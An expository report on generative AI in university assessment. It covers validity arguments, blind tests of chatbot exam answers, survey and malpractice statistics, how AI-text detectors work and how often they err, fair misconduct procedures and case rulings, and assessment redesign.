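Public debate about AI in assessment mostly concerns cheating, but Dawson, Bearman and colleagues argue in *Validity matters more than cheating* (2024) that universities should focus on validity and treat cheating as one of several threats to it.

Dawson and colleagues first point out that cheating is poorly defined. Universities usually define it by listing forbidden acts, and the lists differ. Some scholars even count reading a condensed study guide instead of the set text as cheating. Dawson and colleagues then consider why cheating is wrong. One common answer is that cheats gain an unfair advantage, but where students pass by meeting a fixed standard, one student's unearned mark does not lower another's. A second answer is that cheats miss out on learning, but so do students with part-time jobs, and nobody punishes them. The strongest remaining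 reason is that cheating leads a university to certify abilities that a student has not shown. An exam that a disabled student cannot properly take also misrepresents ability, and Dawson and colleagues see no argument yet that cheating is the more important problem.

Measures against cheating can therefore do more harm than good. Software that monitors students during online exams may deter some cheats but exclude other students. A tool that detects some AI-written essays may give markers false confidence in the rest. Dawson and colleagues also say that institutions should not set rules that students will probably break, because markers then judge the work on the false assumption that everyone obeyed. They regard a take-home essay as a poor basis for a high-stakes mark if it depends on students not using AI and nothing prevents them from doing so. Princeton seems to have reached a similar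 view, since it cut its scheduled take-home finals from 168 to 49 in a year, according to *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026).

Under this approach, if a student's AI use makes the mark meaningless, the student gets no credit for that work. Dawson and colleagues call this "simply assessment, not punishment", but allow further measures for persistent or serious cases.

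Critics think this leaves out the dishonesty of cheating. Makridis and Englander (2020), in *Normative Revisionism about Student Cheating*, argue that cheating is wrong in itself. Bertram Gallant and Rettinger (2026), in *Summer Series Pre-webinar Blog 5*, compare outsourcing work to AI with outsourcing it to a friend, a parent or a paid writer, because in each case the student misrepresents what they know. Dawson and colleagues want to discuss assessment without moralising about students, but they do not claim that cheating is acceptable.

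The critics have a point, because validity and honesty are separate questions. A capable student who is short of time might have a chatbot write the Weimar essay and get 68, the mark the student would have earned unaided. The mark happens to be accurate, but the student has still deceived the marker. Another student might misread an unclear rule and use AI openly. Neither essay is good evidence of ability, so neither should earn credit, but only the first student has been dishonest. A university that looked only at validity would have no reason to treat the two students differently.

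Fairness to students who keep the rules is a harder problem for Dawson and colleagues. They acknowledge that their reply works only where students are judged against a fixed standard, and that even there, graduates who lack the required abilities may devalue everyone else's degree. But employers and master's programmes also use marks to rank applicants, so an honest student with 62 can lose a place to someone who got 68 by using a chatbot. Weak enforcement may make this worse. The Cheat Sheet's *Cheating and Plagiarism May Not Be "Useful Categories of Pedagogic Concern"*, a newsletter article, cites research in which students took a lack of policing as permission to cheat. Students also have little to lose by cheating if the only penalty is losing credit for work they never did.

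Validity is therefore the better guide to designing an assessment and deciding what a mark can show. But validity alone cannot settle how a university should treat a student who has lied, or what it owes to honest students.

### Whether the construct should include AI

Some educators want to change what assessments measure, because graduates will work with AI. At a 2025 conference Dawson said that "the times of assessing what people know are gone", according to Academica's *Postsecondary institutions should focus on redrawing assessments rather than AI-related cheating*. The paper Dawson wrote with Bearman and others is less sweeping, because it accepts that universities sometimes need to assess students without AI.

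Kane's chain shows why the proposal is attractive. If historians in museums and archives routinely use AI to search and summarise documents, an essay written without it is a weaker guide to how a graduate will perform there. In Messick's terms, an assessment that bans AI can measure too little. University students also already use AI widely. In UK surveys cited by Ansari, the share using it for assessed work rose from 53% to 88% in a year, then reached 94% in 2026. These figures don't separate students who asked AI for an explanation from those who handed in AI-written text, but they make it hard to present an unsupervised essay as evidence of unaided skill.

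But adding AI to the construct creates its own problems. Marks may come to depend on which software a student can afford, which is not a skill. Students also need their own knowledge to notice when AI is wrong. A student who has never read about Weimar cannot tell whether a chatbot has exaggerated the role of the treaty. A university that wants marks to cover work with AI has to change the course's stated aim and rubric first, and tell the people who will rely on the marks. It cannot justify old marks by declaring afterwards that AI was part of the task.

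Ansari proposes making these decisions in a fixed order. The assessor first decides what students should learn, then whether they must show it without AI and whether using AI is part of the ability being certified. The assessor chooses a format and sets the rules on AI only after answering these questions. Nobody has yet tested whether this procedure produces more valid assessments, but it prevents a university from writing an AI policy before deciding what its marks are meant to show.

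Students should have to show a skill unaided if they will later need it without AI or need it to supervise AI. For example, a history teacher has to answer a pupil's question on the spot, and a nurse has to notice that a suggested dose is ten times too high. The same applies to basic skills that later courses build on, since the school mathematics trial in Turkey found that students can do well with a chatbot and then do worse than their classmates when they work without it. A degree can include such skills without requiring students to do every assignment unaided.

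A mark can properly certify that a student "can do this with AI" when AI is a normal part of the work, all students have access to suitable tools, and the certificate or course description makes the condition clear. The mark must also depend on the student. One of Ansari's examples asks students to find and correct the errors in an AI-written account of a psychological theory. A chatbot can write this critique too, so the critique alone doesn't show the student's judgement, and Ansari would add a short oral or supervised check. The same problem affects any task that allows AI. If a chatbot given only the essay question would earn 68, a student's 68 is no evidence that the student added anything.

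## Checking whether AI can complete the assessed task

To find out what mark a chatbot would earn, an institution can submit the chatbot's answers in a real assessment without telling the markers. It then records the mark for each task and whether the marker noticed anything wrong.

### How to run a blind test

The first step is to list the tasks that students do unsupervised. Ofqual's *Senior leadership team briefing pack* similarly has schools start by checking which of their qualifications include coursework. Testers then give each task to the models that students currently use, collecting several answers to each question because the same prompt can produce a good answer one time and a poor one the next. They should submit the poor answers for marking too, or the average mark will be too high.

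The AI answers then have to look like students' scripts. When University College London (UCL) tested its mathematics exams, staff copied the answers by hand into exam booklets. At the University of Reading, where the exams were online, technical staff created accounts for 33 fictitious students. The researchers kept AI scripts to about 5% of each module to limit the extra marking, and because they worried that a larger number of similar answers would stand out. They paid for extra markers and got approval from senior managers. The markers learned of the experiment only afterwards.

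An institution should also count how often markers flag scripts from real students. If markers flag 6% of both the AI scripts and the student scripts, their suspicions don't help distinguish between the two.

### The Reading experiment

*A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (Scarfe, Roesch and colleagues, 2024) describes the Reading test, which took place in summer 2023. The researchers entered 63 submissions written by GPT-4 in five psychology modules, alongside 1,134 from real students. Students took these exams at home and could use their notes and the internet, but not AI. Three modules required four short answers of up to 200 words each, and two required a 1,500-word essay. The researchers gave GPT-4 the question, a word count and a request for references, and submitted the output almost unchanged.

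Markers flagged four of the 63 AI submissions for any misconduct or poor practice, leaving 94% unflagged. Only two of the four flags mentioned AI. With so few scripts, the true flagging rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 15%, which is still low. On average, the AI submissions scored just over half a degree classification higher than the students', or a little more than five marks out of 100. Only 16% of student submissions beat the median AI mark in their module.

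The exception was the one final-year module, where the AI essays scored near the bottom of the range. This might mean that GPT-4 was bad at the more abstract reasoning expected of final-year students, but there were only three essays, and Scarfe and colleagues are wary of concluding much from them.

The exam systems had no AI detector, although some markers ran suspicious answers through online detectors. The markers knew about ChatGPT, and their department had told them to look out for answers that seemed too good or cited sources that did not support the claims. Real cheating would probably be harder to spot, since many students would edit the AI text first. The comparison of marks is less certain than the detection rate, because some of the 1,134 student submissions may also have contained AI text.

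### What newer models score

The Reading marks now mainly show what AI could do in 2023. Law schools have tested a longer series of models. When ChatGPT was new, four professors at the University of Minnesota graded its exam answers blind, mixed in with their students' answers. It passed but did not outscore most of the students, according to a Reuters report carried by the Association of American Law Schools.

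Law professors at the University of Maryland have run a similar test several times as models improved, grading the models' answers on the same curve as their students'. GPT-4-turbo got grades from B+ to D. The Faculty Lounge's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+* (2025) reports that three semesters later, in spring 2025, OpenAI's o3 took eight exams and got three A+s and nothing below a B. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 got two A+s, five grades in the A range and one B+, according to TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026).

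The Maryland professors suggest that performance may have levelled off, though they concede that the sample is small. A simpler explanation is that a model that mostly gets As cannot improve much when the top grade is A+. One of o3's grades was also low because the Supreme Court had overturned a central precedent in administrative law after the model's training data ended. A slight difference between the newest model and the last matters little to a law school deciding whether to set these exams as take-home papers.

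The UCL test shows how much results can vary within one subject. Walker, Kalaydzhieva and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI performance in core undergraduate mathematics*, gave ChatGPT-4o all 33 questions from eight first-year exams and had markers grade five answers to each. It averaged 71.1, a low first-class mark. The 128 students averaged 69.1, and chance could explain the difference. But ChatGPT averaged 86.2 in multivariable calculus, where the students averaged 63.7, and only 53.8 in integration, where they averaged 66.8.

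Integration may still be vulnerable to AI despite ChatGPT's low mark. ChatGPT had relied on results that students normally meet in the third year, and the researchers had not given it the lecture notes, which a real student would have. Walker and colleagues therefore call their figures a "crude lower bound". ChatGPT also did badly when it had to decide whether a statement was true and then prove or disprove it. Designing coursework around this weakness would be unwise, since the next model may not have it.

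UCL had written these questions for supervised exams, and Walker and colleagues conclude that the questions would be unfit for unsupervised use. Colleagues elsewhere had told them that some departments use such questions in unsupervised assessments, partly because of financial pressure. The test did not measure detection, because the researchers had disguised the AI scripts as well as they could so that they would be marked fairly.

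*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) reports that AI models did well on case-study questions from business schools when graded against the instructors' own solutions. These questions are open-ended and give incomplete information, which teachers sometimes hope will make tasks harder for AI. Few questions were too hard for every model, and taking the best answer to each question from any model would have scored much higher than the best single model did. A university that tests only one model may therefore underestimate what AI can do, although a student with several answers would not always know which to choose. The grading was automated, with checks against human judgement, so it shows less directly than a blind test what marks a teacher would give.

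### AI agents and smart glasses

In these tests a person gave the model each question and handed in the answer. An AI agent can carry out a series of steps itself, such as opening a web page, reading it and filling in a form. In *Safeguarding Academic Integrity in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025), CVC, which supports online teaching at California's community colleges, relays teachers' reports that agents can complete quizzes, discussions and assignments in Canvas, a widely used online course system. The Modern Language Association warned in October 2025 that agents can do so "without any student involvement", according to 404 Media's *What's the Point of School When AI Can Do Your Homework?* The University of Missouri System's *The scope of the problem* reports that some agents can do most of the work in a Canvas course with little or no human help.

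These warnings don't include measurements, such as the marks an agent would earn, but they change what an institution needs to test. Weekly quizzes and discussion posts carry few marks, and teachers have often treated them as evidence that a student was at least taking part. If an agent can complete them all, a full record of activity no longer shows that the student opened the course.

Supervised exams are also less secure than they were, because students can wear smart glasses that connect to an AI model. In Times Higher Education's *'Checkmate' looms for traditional tests amid AI glasses epidemic* (2026), an assessment expert calls a case in New Zealand "the tip of the iceberg" and argues that banning the glasses will not solve the problem. *Ofqual must move 'fast' on smart tech cheating* (Kenney, 2026) reports that Ofqual's chief regulator, Sir Ian Bauckham, said in June 2026 that the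 regulator had to "move really fast" on such devices. In November he wrote to exam boards about them in a *Letter to awarding organisations about misuse of AI and wearable technology*.

In 2026, the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology tried six ways of detecting the glasses. It concluded that the most reliable defence is still staff who enforce device bans, patrol the room and inspect the frames of students' glasses.

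It is hard to say how common this kind of cheating is. England's malpractice statistics put phones, smartwatches and other communication devices in a single category, with 2,225 cases in summer 2025. Many of those students may only have forgotten to hand in a phone, since bringing one into the room is an offence even if the student doesn't use it.

### Using AI, submitting its text and getting caught

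Journalists covering AI cheating often confuse three very different numbers: how many students use AI, how many hand in text that AI wrote, and how many are caught.

The best recent UK source for the first two is a survey of 1,054 full-time undergraduates in December 2025, which Stephenson and Armstrong (2026) report in *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* for the Higher Education Policy Institute, a think tank. This is the survey behind the 94% figure for AI use in assessed work. The most common uses were getting an explanation of a concept (61%) and summarising an article (49%), which many courses allow. Far fewer students had put AI text into their work:

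| Share of UK undergraduates who had | 2024 survey | 2025 survey | 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used AI for any purpose | 66% | 92% | 95% |
| Included AI text in assessed work after editing it | 13% | 25% | 25% |
| Included AI text in assessed work directly | 3% | 8% | 12% |

Adding the last two rows together would overstate the total, because a student may have done both. Students were also asked whether they had *ever* done these things, so one sentence in one essay counts the same as a whole dissertation.

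Even the 12% is not a cheating rate, because some courses now encourage or require AI, and 15% of the students thought it acceptable to include AI text directly. Students who broke the rules may also not have admitted it. Sampling error would not easily explain the rise from 8% to 12%. The 3% for 2024 is less comparable, because a different organisation ran that poll and the answer options have changed since then.

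Far fewer students are caught. Ofqual's *Malpractice in GCSE, AS and A level* (2025) reports 100 cases of plagiarism involving AI in summer 2025, up from 85 a year earlier, among about 1.38 million students, or about seven cases per 100,000. But most of those students had little opportunity to hand in AI text, because GCSEs and A levels now consist mainly of exams. The main worry is the long essay worth 20% of the marks in A-level history and English.

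The count includes only cases that ended in a penalty. According to Ofqual's 2025 delivery report, exam boards use detection software and moderators' checks of coursework to look for AI misuse, and they record confirmed cases as plagiarism. A case that the software, the moderator and the teacher all miss is not counted. In a letter to exam boards on 2 March, Ofqual (2026) described the number of detected cases as "relatively low" but reported significant concern among teachers and school leaders about "the real extent of AI misuse". Bauckham told Schools Week, in *Ofqual boss hears pupils' confessions on AI*, that pupils privately admit to using AI for their work and ask him not to tell their teachers.

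The Reading experiment shows that the number of students caught can be far below the number who submit AI text. If 120 of 1,000 students handed in an essay written entirely by AI and markers noticed 6% of them, the university would record about seven cases. If markers noticed 12%, it would record about 14, so recorded cases would double even though the amount of cheating had not changed. FE Week reports that Ofqual has similarly cautioned that a rise in reported malpractice may reflect better detection.

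### Whether cheating has risen since ChatGPT

England's exam statistics start before ChatGPT's release, so they allow a rough comparison. There were about 85 plagiarism cases in summer 2022 and about 90 in summer 2023, the first exam season after the release. The number rose to about 155 in 2024, then fell to about 125 in 2025. These counts exclude cases that combined plagiarism with another offence, and including them brings the 2025 total to about 135. Student malpractice of all kinds rose from 4,090 cases in 2022 to 5,025 in 2025, but plagiarism made up no more than 3% of cases in any year, so AI plagiarism explains very little of that rise.

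Students may also be using AI in place of older ways of cheating. Going by Ofqual's percentages, plagiarism without AI fell from roughly 70 cases to 35 between 2024 and 2025, while plagiarism with AI rose. If a student who would once have copied from a website now uses a chatbot, AI cheating rises without any increase in the number of students who cheat. These counts are small and Ofqual rounds them, so they are only weak evidence of such a change.

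Grades provide mixed, indirect evidence. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues found no robust rise in grades in the US courses that relied most on unsupervised work. Times Higher Education's *Grade inflation much higher in 'AI-exposed' degrees* reports that Chirikov did find grade inflation in degrees more exposed to AI, in writing and coding homework but not to the same extent in exams taken in person. If students had generally improved or grading had generally become more lenient, exam marks should have risen too, so Chirikov's result suggests that AI did some of the homework. Rismanchian and colleagues found a similar split in placement tests, where students did better on word problems only when unsupervised. Neither result shows how many students broke a rule, because some of the homework may have allowed AI.

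More unsupervised work therefore probably contains AI text now than in 2022, but it is much less clear that more students cheat. Bauckham told MPs in January 2026 that Ofqual was commissioning work on how far the risk had already developed, according to Heart's *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026). Ofqual has also been comparing students' exam performance with their long coursework essays. A polished essay and a poor exam from one student don't prove cheating, since some people write badly under pressure. But if the gap between essay and exam marks has widened across a whole subject since 2022, exam pressure is unlikely to be the reason.

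## Handling suspected AI use

A widening gap between essay and exam marks in a subject can suggest that AI is writing some of the essays, but it cannot show which ones, so a teacher who suspects a particular student needs evidence about that student's work. Many institutions start with a detector, which is software that estimates from the text alone whether AI wrote it.

### How detectors work

Some detectors measure how predictable a text is. Language models tend to generate probable tokens, so other language models usually assign high probabilities to their text too. The detector uses a model to compute the probability of each token given the ones before it, then averages the logarithms of these probabilities and reverses the sign. A low result means the text is predictable. Researchers call this quantity entropy, and its exponential is called perplexity.

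Human writing can also be predictable. Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, measured the entropy of Czech texts. In a collection drawn mostly from newspapers and magazines, AI text averaged 2.14 and human text 3.30, so a cut-off halfway between them would separate the two well. But human thesis abstracts from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, averaged 2.34, and the same cut-off would have flagged most of them as AI-written.

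Other detectors are trained classifiers. Developers give a neural network many texts labelled as human or AI, and it learns patterns that distinguish them. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes how the company Pangram trains its detector. Pangram pairs each human text with a closely matching AI text so that the network cannot simply learn to recognise certain topics. It also retrains the network on difficult examples to reduce false alarms. Turnitin, whose plagiarism checker many universities already use, trained its detector on AI text and on student writing from its own archive, according to the University of Melbourne's *Turnitin's AI writing detection tool*.

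A watermark is a hidden pattern that an AI company adds as its model generates text. In one common design, a secret key divides the possible next tokens into two equal groups at each step, and the software slightly favours one group. Anyone with the key can count the tokens from the favoured groups. In ordinary writing, about half the tokens come from these groups, while a long watermarked text contains far more of them than chance would explain. A watermark is more direct evidence of AI use than writing style, but it works only if the company adds one and lets others check for it, and a student can choose a model without one.

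### What a score means

Detector scores are easy to misread because they use different scales. Turnitin reports the percentage of a text that it classifies as AI-written, so a score of 40% does not mean a 40% chance that the student used AI. GPTZero, another widely used detector, estimates how likely a text is to be human, AI or a mixture, and reports the most likely category. Someone also has to choose the threshold for flagging a text. A lower threshold catches more AI text but wrongly flags more human text.

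Even a correct flag doesn't show how a student used AI. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had a Gemini model improve the prose of 642 published research abstracts. Pangram flagged 64% of the rewritten abstracts from 2013–15 and 80% of those from 2023–25, and GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. The instructions to Gemini allowed much more than grammar correction, and some courses would forbid such rewriting, so Karr and colleagues' conclusion that detectors penalize acceptable editing is too strong. But a flagged essay may well contain a student's own argument in sentences polished by AI, and where a course allows polishing, the flag is not evidence of misconduct.

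The false positive rate, the share of students' own work that a detector wrongly flags, is also different from the share of flags that are wrong. The second figure depends on how many essays AI wrote. Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays with a detector that catches 80% of AI text and has a false positive rate of 1%:

| | If AI wrote 20% of the essays | If AI wrote 3% of the essays |
|---|---|---|
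| AI-written essays | 2,000 | 300 |
| AI-written essays flagged | 1,600 | 240 |
| Students' own essays | 8,000 | 9,700 |
| Students' own essays flagged | 80 | 97 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | About 5% | About 29% |

The detector is equally accurate in both columns, but its flags are less trustworthy in the second because there are fewer AI-written essays to find and more honest students to flag by mistake. A university rarely knows which column applies to a particular course, since surveys of AI use don't show how many essays in that course contain AI text. Lowering the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would reduce the share of wrong flags in the second column to about 4%.

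Small error rates also add up over a degree. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of human-written essays and its errors were independent, a student who wrote 30 essays would have a 26% chance of at least one false flag. The errors probably aren't independent, because a student whose style resembles AI text may be flagged repeatedly while most students never are. In one complaint to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), the ombudsman for higher education in England and Wales, a student pointed out that the same software had flagged an earlier essay that the university later accepted as the student's own. The OIA upheld the complaint, according to its case summary *AI and academic misconduct*.

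### Independent tests of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai

The best commercial detectors now make few mistakes on human text. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested three of them on 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, reviews, novels and résumés, and on matching passages from four AI models. The research group Epoch AI ran a similar test in June 2026 with 495 passages by 99 published authors and with newer models, including GPT-5.5. The table adds results from Karr and colleagues for the abstracts published in 2013–15 and for new abstracts AI wrote from the articles.

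| Test | Error | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six everyday genres, 2025 | Human text flagged | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| | AI text missed | 1–3% | 0.3–3% | 3–37% |
| Published authors, 2026 | Human text flagged | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| | AI text missed | 0% | 1% | 0.3% |
| Research abstracts, 2026 | Human text flagged | 0% | 0% | Not tested |
| | AI text missed | 3% | 15–16% | Not tested |

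The first test used the same threshold of 0.5 for all three tools, and the ranges show how results varied with the model that wrote the text. Originality.ai missed 37% of passages by Claude Opus 4 but only 3% of those by Gemini 2.0 Flash. With no false positives in 495 passages, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. All these tools miss more AI text when someone has rewritten it, so the absence of a flag does not prove that a student wrote an essay.

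None of this writing was coursework. In the closest large test, *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) examined essays from 7,462 applications to a US master's programme. GPTZero flagged virtually no essays from the three admissions cycles before applicants could use ChatGPT, which suggests that it rarely mistook ordinary applicants' prose for AI text. In 2025 it flagged at least one essay from 56% of applicants, although the programme banned AI.

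The same reasoning casts doubt on Karr and colleagues' warning that detectors treat disciplines unevenly. Their evidence is that Pangram flagged 27% of recent theology abstracts and 2% of recent chemistry abstracts. But it flagged none of the theology abstracts from 2013–15, so greater use of AI by theologians is a likelier explanation than mistaken flags.

Results for student coursework are worse. *Trusting AI to detect AI?* (2026) tested 13 detectors on more than 280,000 samples of student work. The detectors performed acceptably on long theses but failed systematically on short assignments and computer code. A school that sets 200-word answers therefore cannot rely on results from 500-word passages by professional writers.

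Good results for one tool don't carry over to another, either. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared Pangram and GPTZero on 1,000 articles, and they disagreed on 118. In almost all of these, Pangram classified the article as AI-written and GPTZero classified it as human-written. None of the three tests in the table included Turnitin, so a university can't use Pangram's results to justify relying on Turnitin. Turnitin reported a false positive rate of 4% for individual sentences but declined to make its detector available for testing, according to Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work?*

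### Writers of English as a second language

The best-known evidence of unfairness comes from a 2023 study in which Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 English-test essays by Chinese students and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the Chinese students' essays and 5.1% of the American ones. Vocabulary seemed to explain much of the difference. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports that the detectors flagged the American essays much more often after ChatGPT had simplified their wording. Many of the detectors measured how easy it was to predict the next word, and a limited vocabulary makes that easier.

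The better new detectors do not seem to show this bias. Isley and colleagues found no evidence that GPTZero wrongly flagged international applicants more often than domestic ones. Al Ali and colleagues found no systematic bias against non-native writers of Czech in three types of detector, one of them commercial. Grammatical errors made the non-native essays less predictable to the model than the native ones. These findings may not hold for every student, because applicants to a competitive master's programme probably write better English than many first-year students, and Czech grammar is more complex than English grammar.

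Free detectors can still be extremely unreliable. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 openly available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native writers had sent to an editing company before ChatGPT's release. Four detectors wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the manuscripts, and four others flagged practically all of them. Those last four also flagged practically all the versions corrected by native-speaking editors, so they were useless for academic writing in general, not just for non-native English. A teacher who checks an essay with the first free detector they find may be using a similar one.

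### Whether universities should use detectors

The main argument for detectors is that people are not very good at spotting AI text. Markers in the Reading experiment flagged only 6% of the AI submissions. In Isley and colleagues' study, five admissions officers judged essays, about half of which were AI-written according to GPTZero. When the officers leaned towards thinking an essay was AI-written, their judgment matched GPTZero's classification only 68% of the time. If a university bans detectors, its investigations will start from suspicions like these, which may be no fairer than detectors to students with an unusual style. The University of Melbourne has kept Turnitin's detector on the basis that a high score does not automatically lead to an allegation.

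To control the risk, Jabarian and Imas suggest that an institution first decide the highest false positive rate it will accept, then use texts of known origin to find the threshold that meets it. With a limit of 0.5%, Pangram still caught nearly all the AI text in their test. For a university, the right texts would be its own students' essays from before ChatGPT.

Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's AI detector in 2023. It had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin the year before, so a false positive rate of 1% would have meant about 750 wrongly flagged papers. Vanderbilt also objected that Turnitin did not explain how the detector reached its results. That objection remains strong even though detectors have improved. A plagiarism report shows the matching source, so the student and a panel can compare the two texts, but an AI score gives them nothing similar to check.

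Critics sometimes overstate their case by relying on old results. *Catching the wrong students* (Aformeziem, 2026) cites a test that found detectors only 39.5% accurate on AI text, and a 2023 test by Weber-Wulff and colleagues that found none fit for high-stakes decisions. Jabarian and Imas regard the 2023 test as out of date. Even so, the Office for Students concluded in November 2026 that detectors do not "consistently and reliably" identify AI use, and that universities usually cannot establish conclusively whether a student followed their AI policy.

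A university can reasonably use a well-tested detector to decide which essays to examine more closely, but it should not find a student guilty on the score alone. The policy also has to account for delays, which make it much harder for students to remember how they wrote an essay. UMSU, the student union at Melbourne, describes a student who received a formal accusation four months after handing in an essay written during a difficult period.

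### Invented references, drafts and conversations

Language models sometimes cite books and articles that do not exist. Both sides can check an invented reference, unlike a detector score. It is good evidence that AI contributed something, though it does not show how much. Erasmus Magazine's *AI in thesis is not always fraud, rules highest education court* describes three rulings from summer 2026 that show how much depends on the explanation. They were made by the Dutch Council of State, the country's highest court for education disputes.

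A marketing student at Groningen admitted asking ChatGPT to reorganise a finished bibliography, which introduced errors. An earlier version of the bibliography had no invented references. The university still found fraud, because the thesis cited three sources missing from the bibliography, and the university assumed these were also invented. The judge searched online and found all three. The court ruled for the student, holding that careless referencing was a reason for a lower mark, not for a finding of fraud. A Rotterdam student lost their case after having ChatGPT compile whole bibliographies and leaving out the AI declarations that the course required.

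The third student, from Maastricht, denied using AI and blamed errors in the references on a poor internet connection, incomplete notes and dyslexia. The student submitted the notes, but the judge could not find the errors in them and concluded that fraud was the best explanation.

Drafts can count for or against a student. A file history that shows an argument developing over two weeks, with false starts and rewritten paragraphs, supports the student's claim to have written the work. A history in which 2,000 words appear in one paste needs an explanation, but the student may have written them in another program. A long history doesn't prove authorship either, since a student can type out AI text by hand. Missing drafts are weak evidence of AI use if nobody told students to keep them.

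A conversation about the work can reveal whether the student understands it. The examiner might ask why the essay rejects a particular historian's view, or how the student found a source. If the student cannot explain the main argument, the examiner has reason to investigate further. But an honest student may do badly because of nerves or forgetting, and a student who used AI may have studied the result carefully. In one OIA case, an international student failed such a conversation and received a mark of zero, then complained that it had taken place too long after submission. The OIA found that the university had relied too heavily on the conversation and had not given the student a fair chance to respond, according to Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool*.

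Panels can also misunderstand what they hear. Aformeziem reports that one student, who spoke English as a second language, told a panel about looking up synonyms on Google, and the panel treated this as a confession of paraphrasing with AI. The OIA criticised the university for not considering whether Turnitin's detector might be less reliable for such students. It upheld only part of the complaint, because the university had reasonably found, as a separate matter, that the student had colluded with someone else. In another case, the OIA rejected the complaint of a student who admitted in the conversation that AI had helped write a dissertation, after leaving this off the declaration form.

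### A fair procedure

The OIA's *Casework note* sets out what it expects from universities, and schools could follow most of the same steps:

1. Check what the course told students about AI. If it allowed grammar tools, using one was not misconduct.
2. Examine the work and identify the passages that caused suspicion. Decide whether the concern is about all of the work or only part of it.
3. Write to the student, explaining which rule they may have broken and why the university thinks so. Send all the evidence, including any detector report, give enough notice of the meeting, and tell the student where to get support.
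4. Ask the student about the content of the work and how they produced it, and invite them to supply notes and drafts. Make allowance for the time since they wrote it. If the university relies on file data or on a comparison with earlier work, explain what it thinks these show and let the student reply.
5. Consider whether a disability or a second language might explain the writing style, or might have led the student to misunderstand the rules.
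6. Decide on all the evidence. The university has to prove its case, and the student does not have to disprove it.
7. Give reasons for the finding and for the penalty, including why a lighter one would not do. The OIA considers it good practice to teach students instead of punishing them for minor or first offences.
8. Keep full records, so that the student can make an effective appeal.

English and Welsh universities generally decide these cases on the balance of probabilities, meaning they must find that misconduct is more likely than not. The Dutch court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. The lower standard makes it especially important not to rely on a detector alone. In the example where AI wrote 3% of the essays, 71% of flagged essays were AI-written. A panel that treated each flag as enough to meet the lower standard would find all 337 flagged students guilty, including 97 who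 had written their own essays.

### The Adelphi case

In January 2026, a New York trial court overturned a finding of AI misconduct against Orion Newby, a student in a support programme for autistic students at Adelphi University (*Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, Marber, 2026). According to the judgment, Newby, then a first-year student, handed in an essay for a world civilisation course in November 2024 after getting help from one of the programme's tutors. Turnitin gave the essay an AI score of 100%, and the professor marked it zero.

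Newby denied using AI to write the essay. The professor reported that Newby had admitted using Grammarly, a writing assistant that corrects grammar and can also generate text. Newby's parents ran the essay through two other detectors, and both gave a 0% chance of AI writing. Adelphi's academic integrity officer nevertheless recorded a violation and ordered Newby to attend a plagiarism workshop. The professor then emailed Newby to say that he had expected the office to reach its own decision, but that its system seemed to treat students as responsible unless they objected again. Newby appealed, and the same officer rejected the appeal.

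Adelphi argued in court papers that Turnitin was reliable, and that the professor had also drawn on years of experience and considered the essay's content, according to Newsday. Marber annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to remove it from Newby's record. The professor's email had undermined the accusation, and Adelphi had broken its own rules by not letting Newby bring an adviser, ignoring the other detectors' results, and letting one person decide both the case and the appeal. Marber did not rule on whether Turnitin's score was accurate or who wrote the essay.

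## Redesigning assessment: supervised, restricted and AI-permitted work

Disputes like Orion Newby's start after the student has handed in the work, when it may be impossible to establish who wrote it. Secured assessment avoids them by testing students under conditions that give good grounds for believing the work is their own, such as a supervised or oral exam. Securing every assignment would mean losing most long projects, so a university has to decide which outcomes students must show unaided, then where in the course to test those under secure conditions, and finally what to leave open to AI.

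### Deciding what to secure

The choice between supervised, restricted and AI-permitted work depends first on whether the assessment is meant to measure how well students use AI. A history department might decide that graduates must be able to interpret an unfamiliar document and argue from evidence without help, because they will need both skills to judge a chatbot's answers. Students can show both skills in an exam room. They have to write a 10,000-word dissertation elsewhere, but an examiner can question them about its sources and argument.

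The department then has to choose between including a secured task in every module and securing outcomes across the whole degree. TEQSA, Australia's higher education regulator, described both routes, and a mixture of the two, in *Enacting assessment reform in a time of artificial intelligence* (2025). Module leaders can each add a secured task without consulting anyone, but students may then face an exam in every subject. Planning across the degree requires fewer secured tasks, but module leaders have to agree on who tests what. In its 2023 guidance, TEQSA had already asked universities to base their judgements on several kinds of assessment and to prepare students for a society where AI is everywhere.

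Some universities have set deadlines for changing their assessment. From January 2027, UNSW, a university in Sydney, will require programmes to use secure assessment to check that students have achieved the programme's overall learning outcomes (UNSW, 2026). Requirements for planning assessment across a programme take effect a year later.

### The two-lane model

The best-known version of this approach comes from the University of Sydney, which sorts every assessment into one of two lanes. The University of Sydney's *Frequently asked questions about the two-lane approach to assessment* compares them roughly as follows:

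| | Lane 1: secure | Lane 2: open |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Checking what students have learned | Helping students learn |
| Level of planning | Mainly the whole degree | Mainly the individual unit |
| Conditions | Supervised, in person | Unsupervised |
| Use of AI | The examiner may allow or forbid it | Students use it where relevant, with guidance |

A secure assessment can still allow AI. An examiner could give students a chatbot in a supervised room and watch how they question it, check its answers and correct its mistakes.

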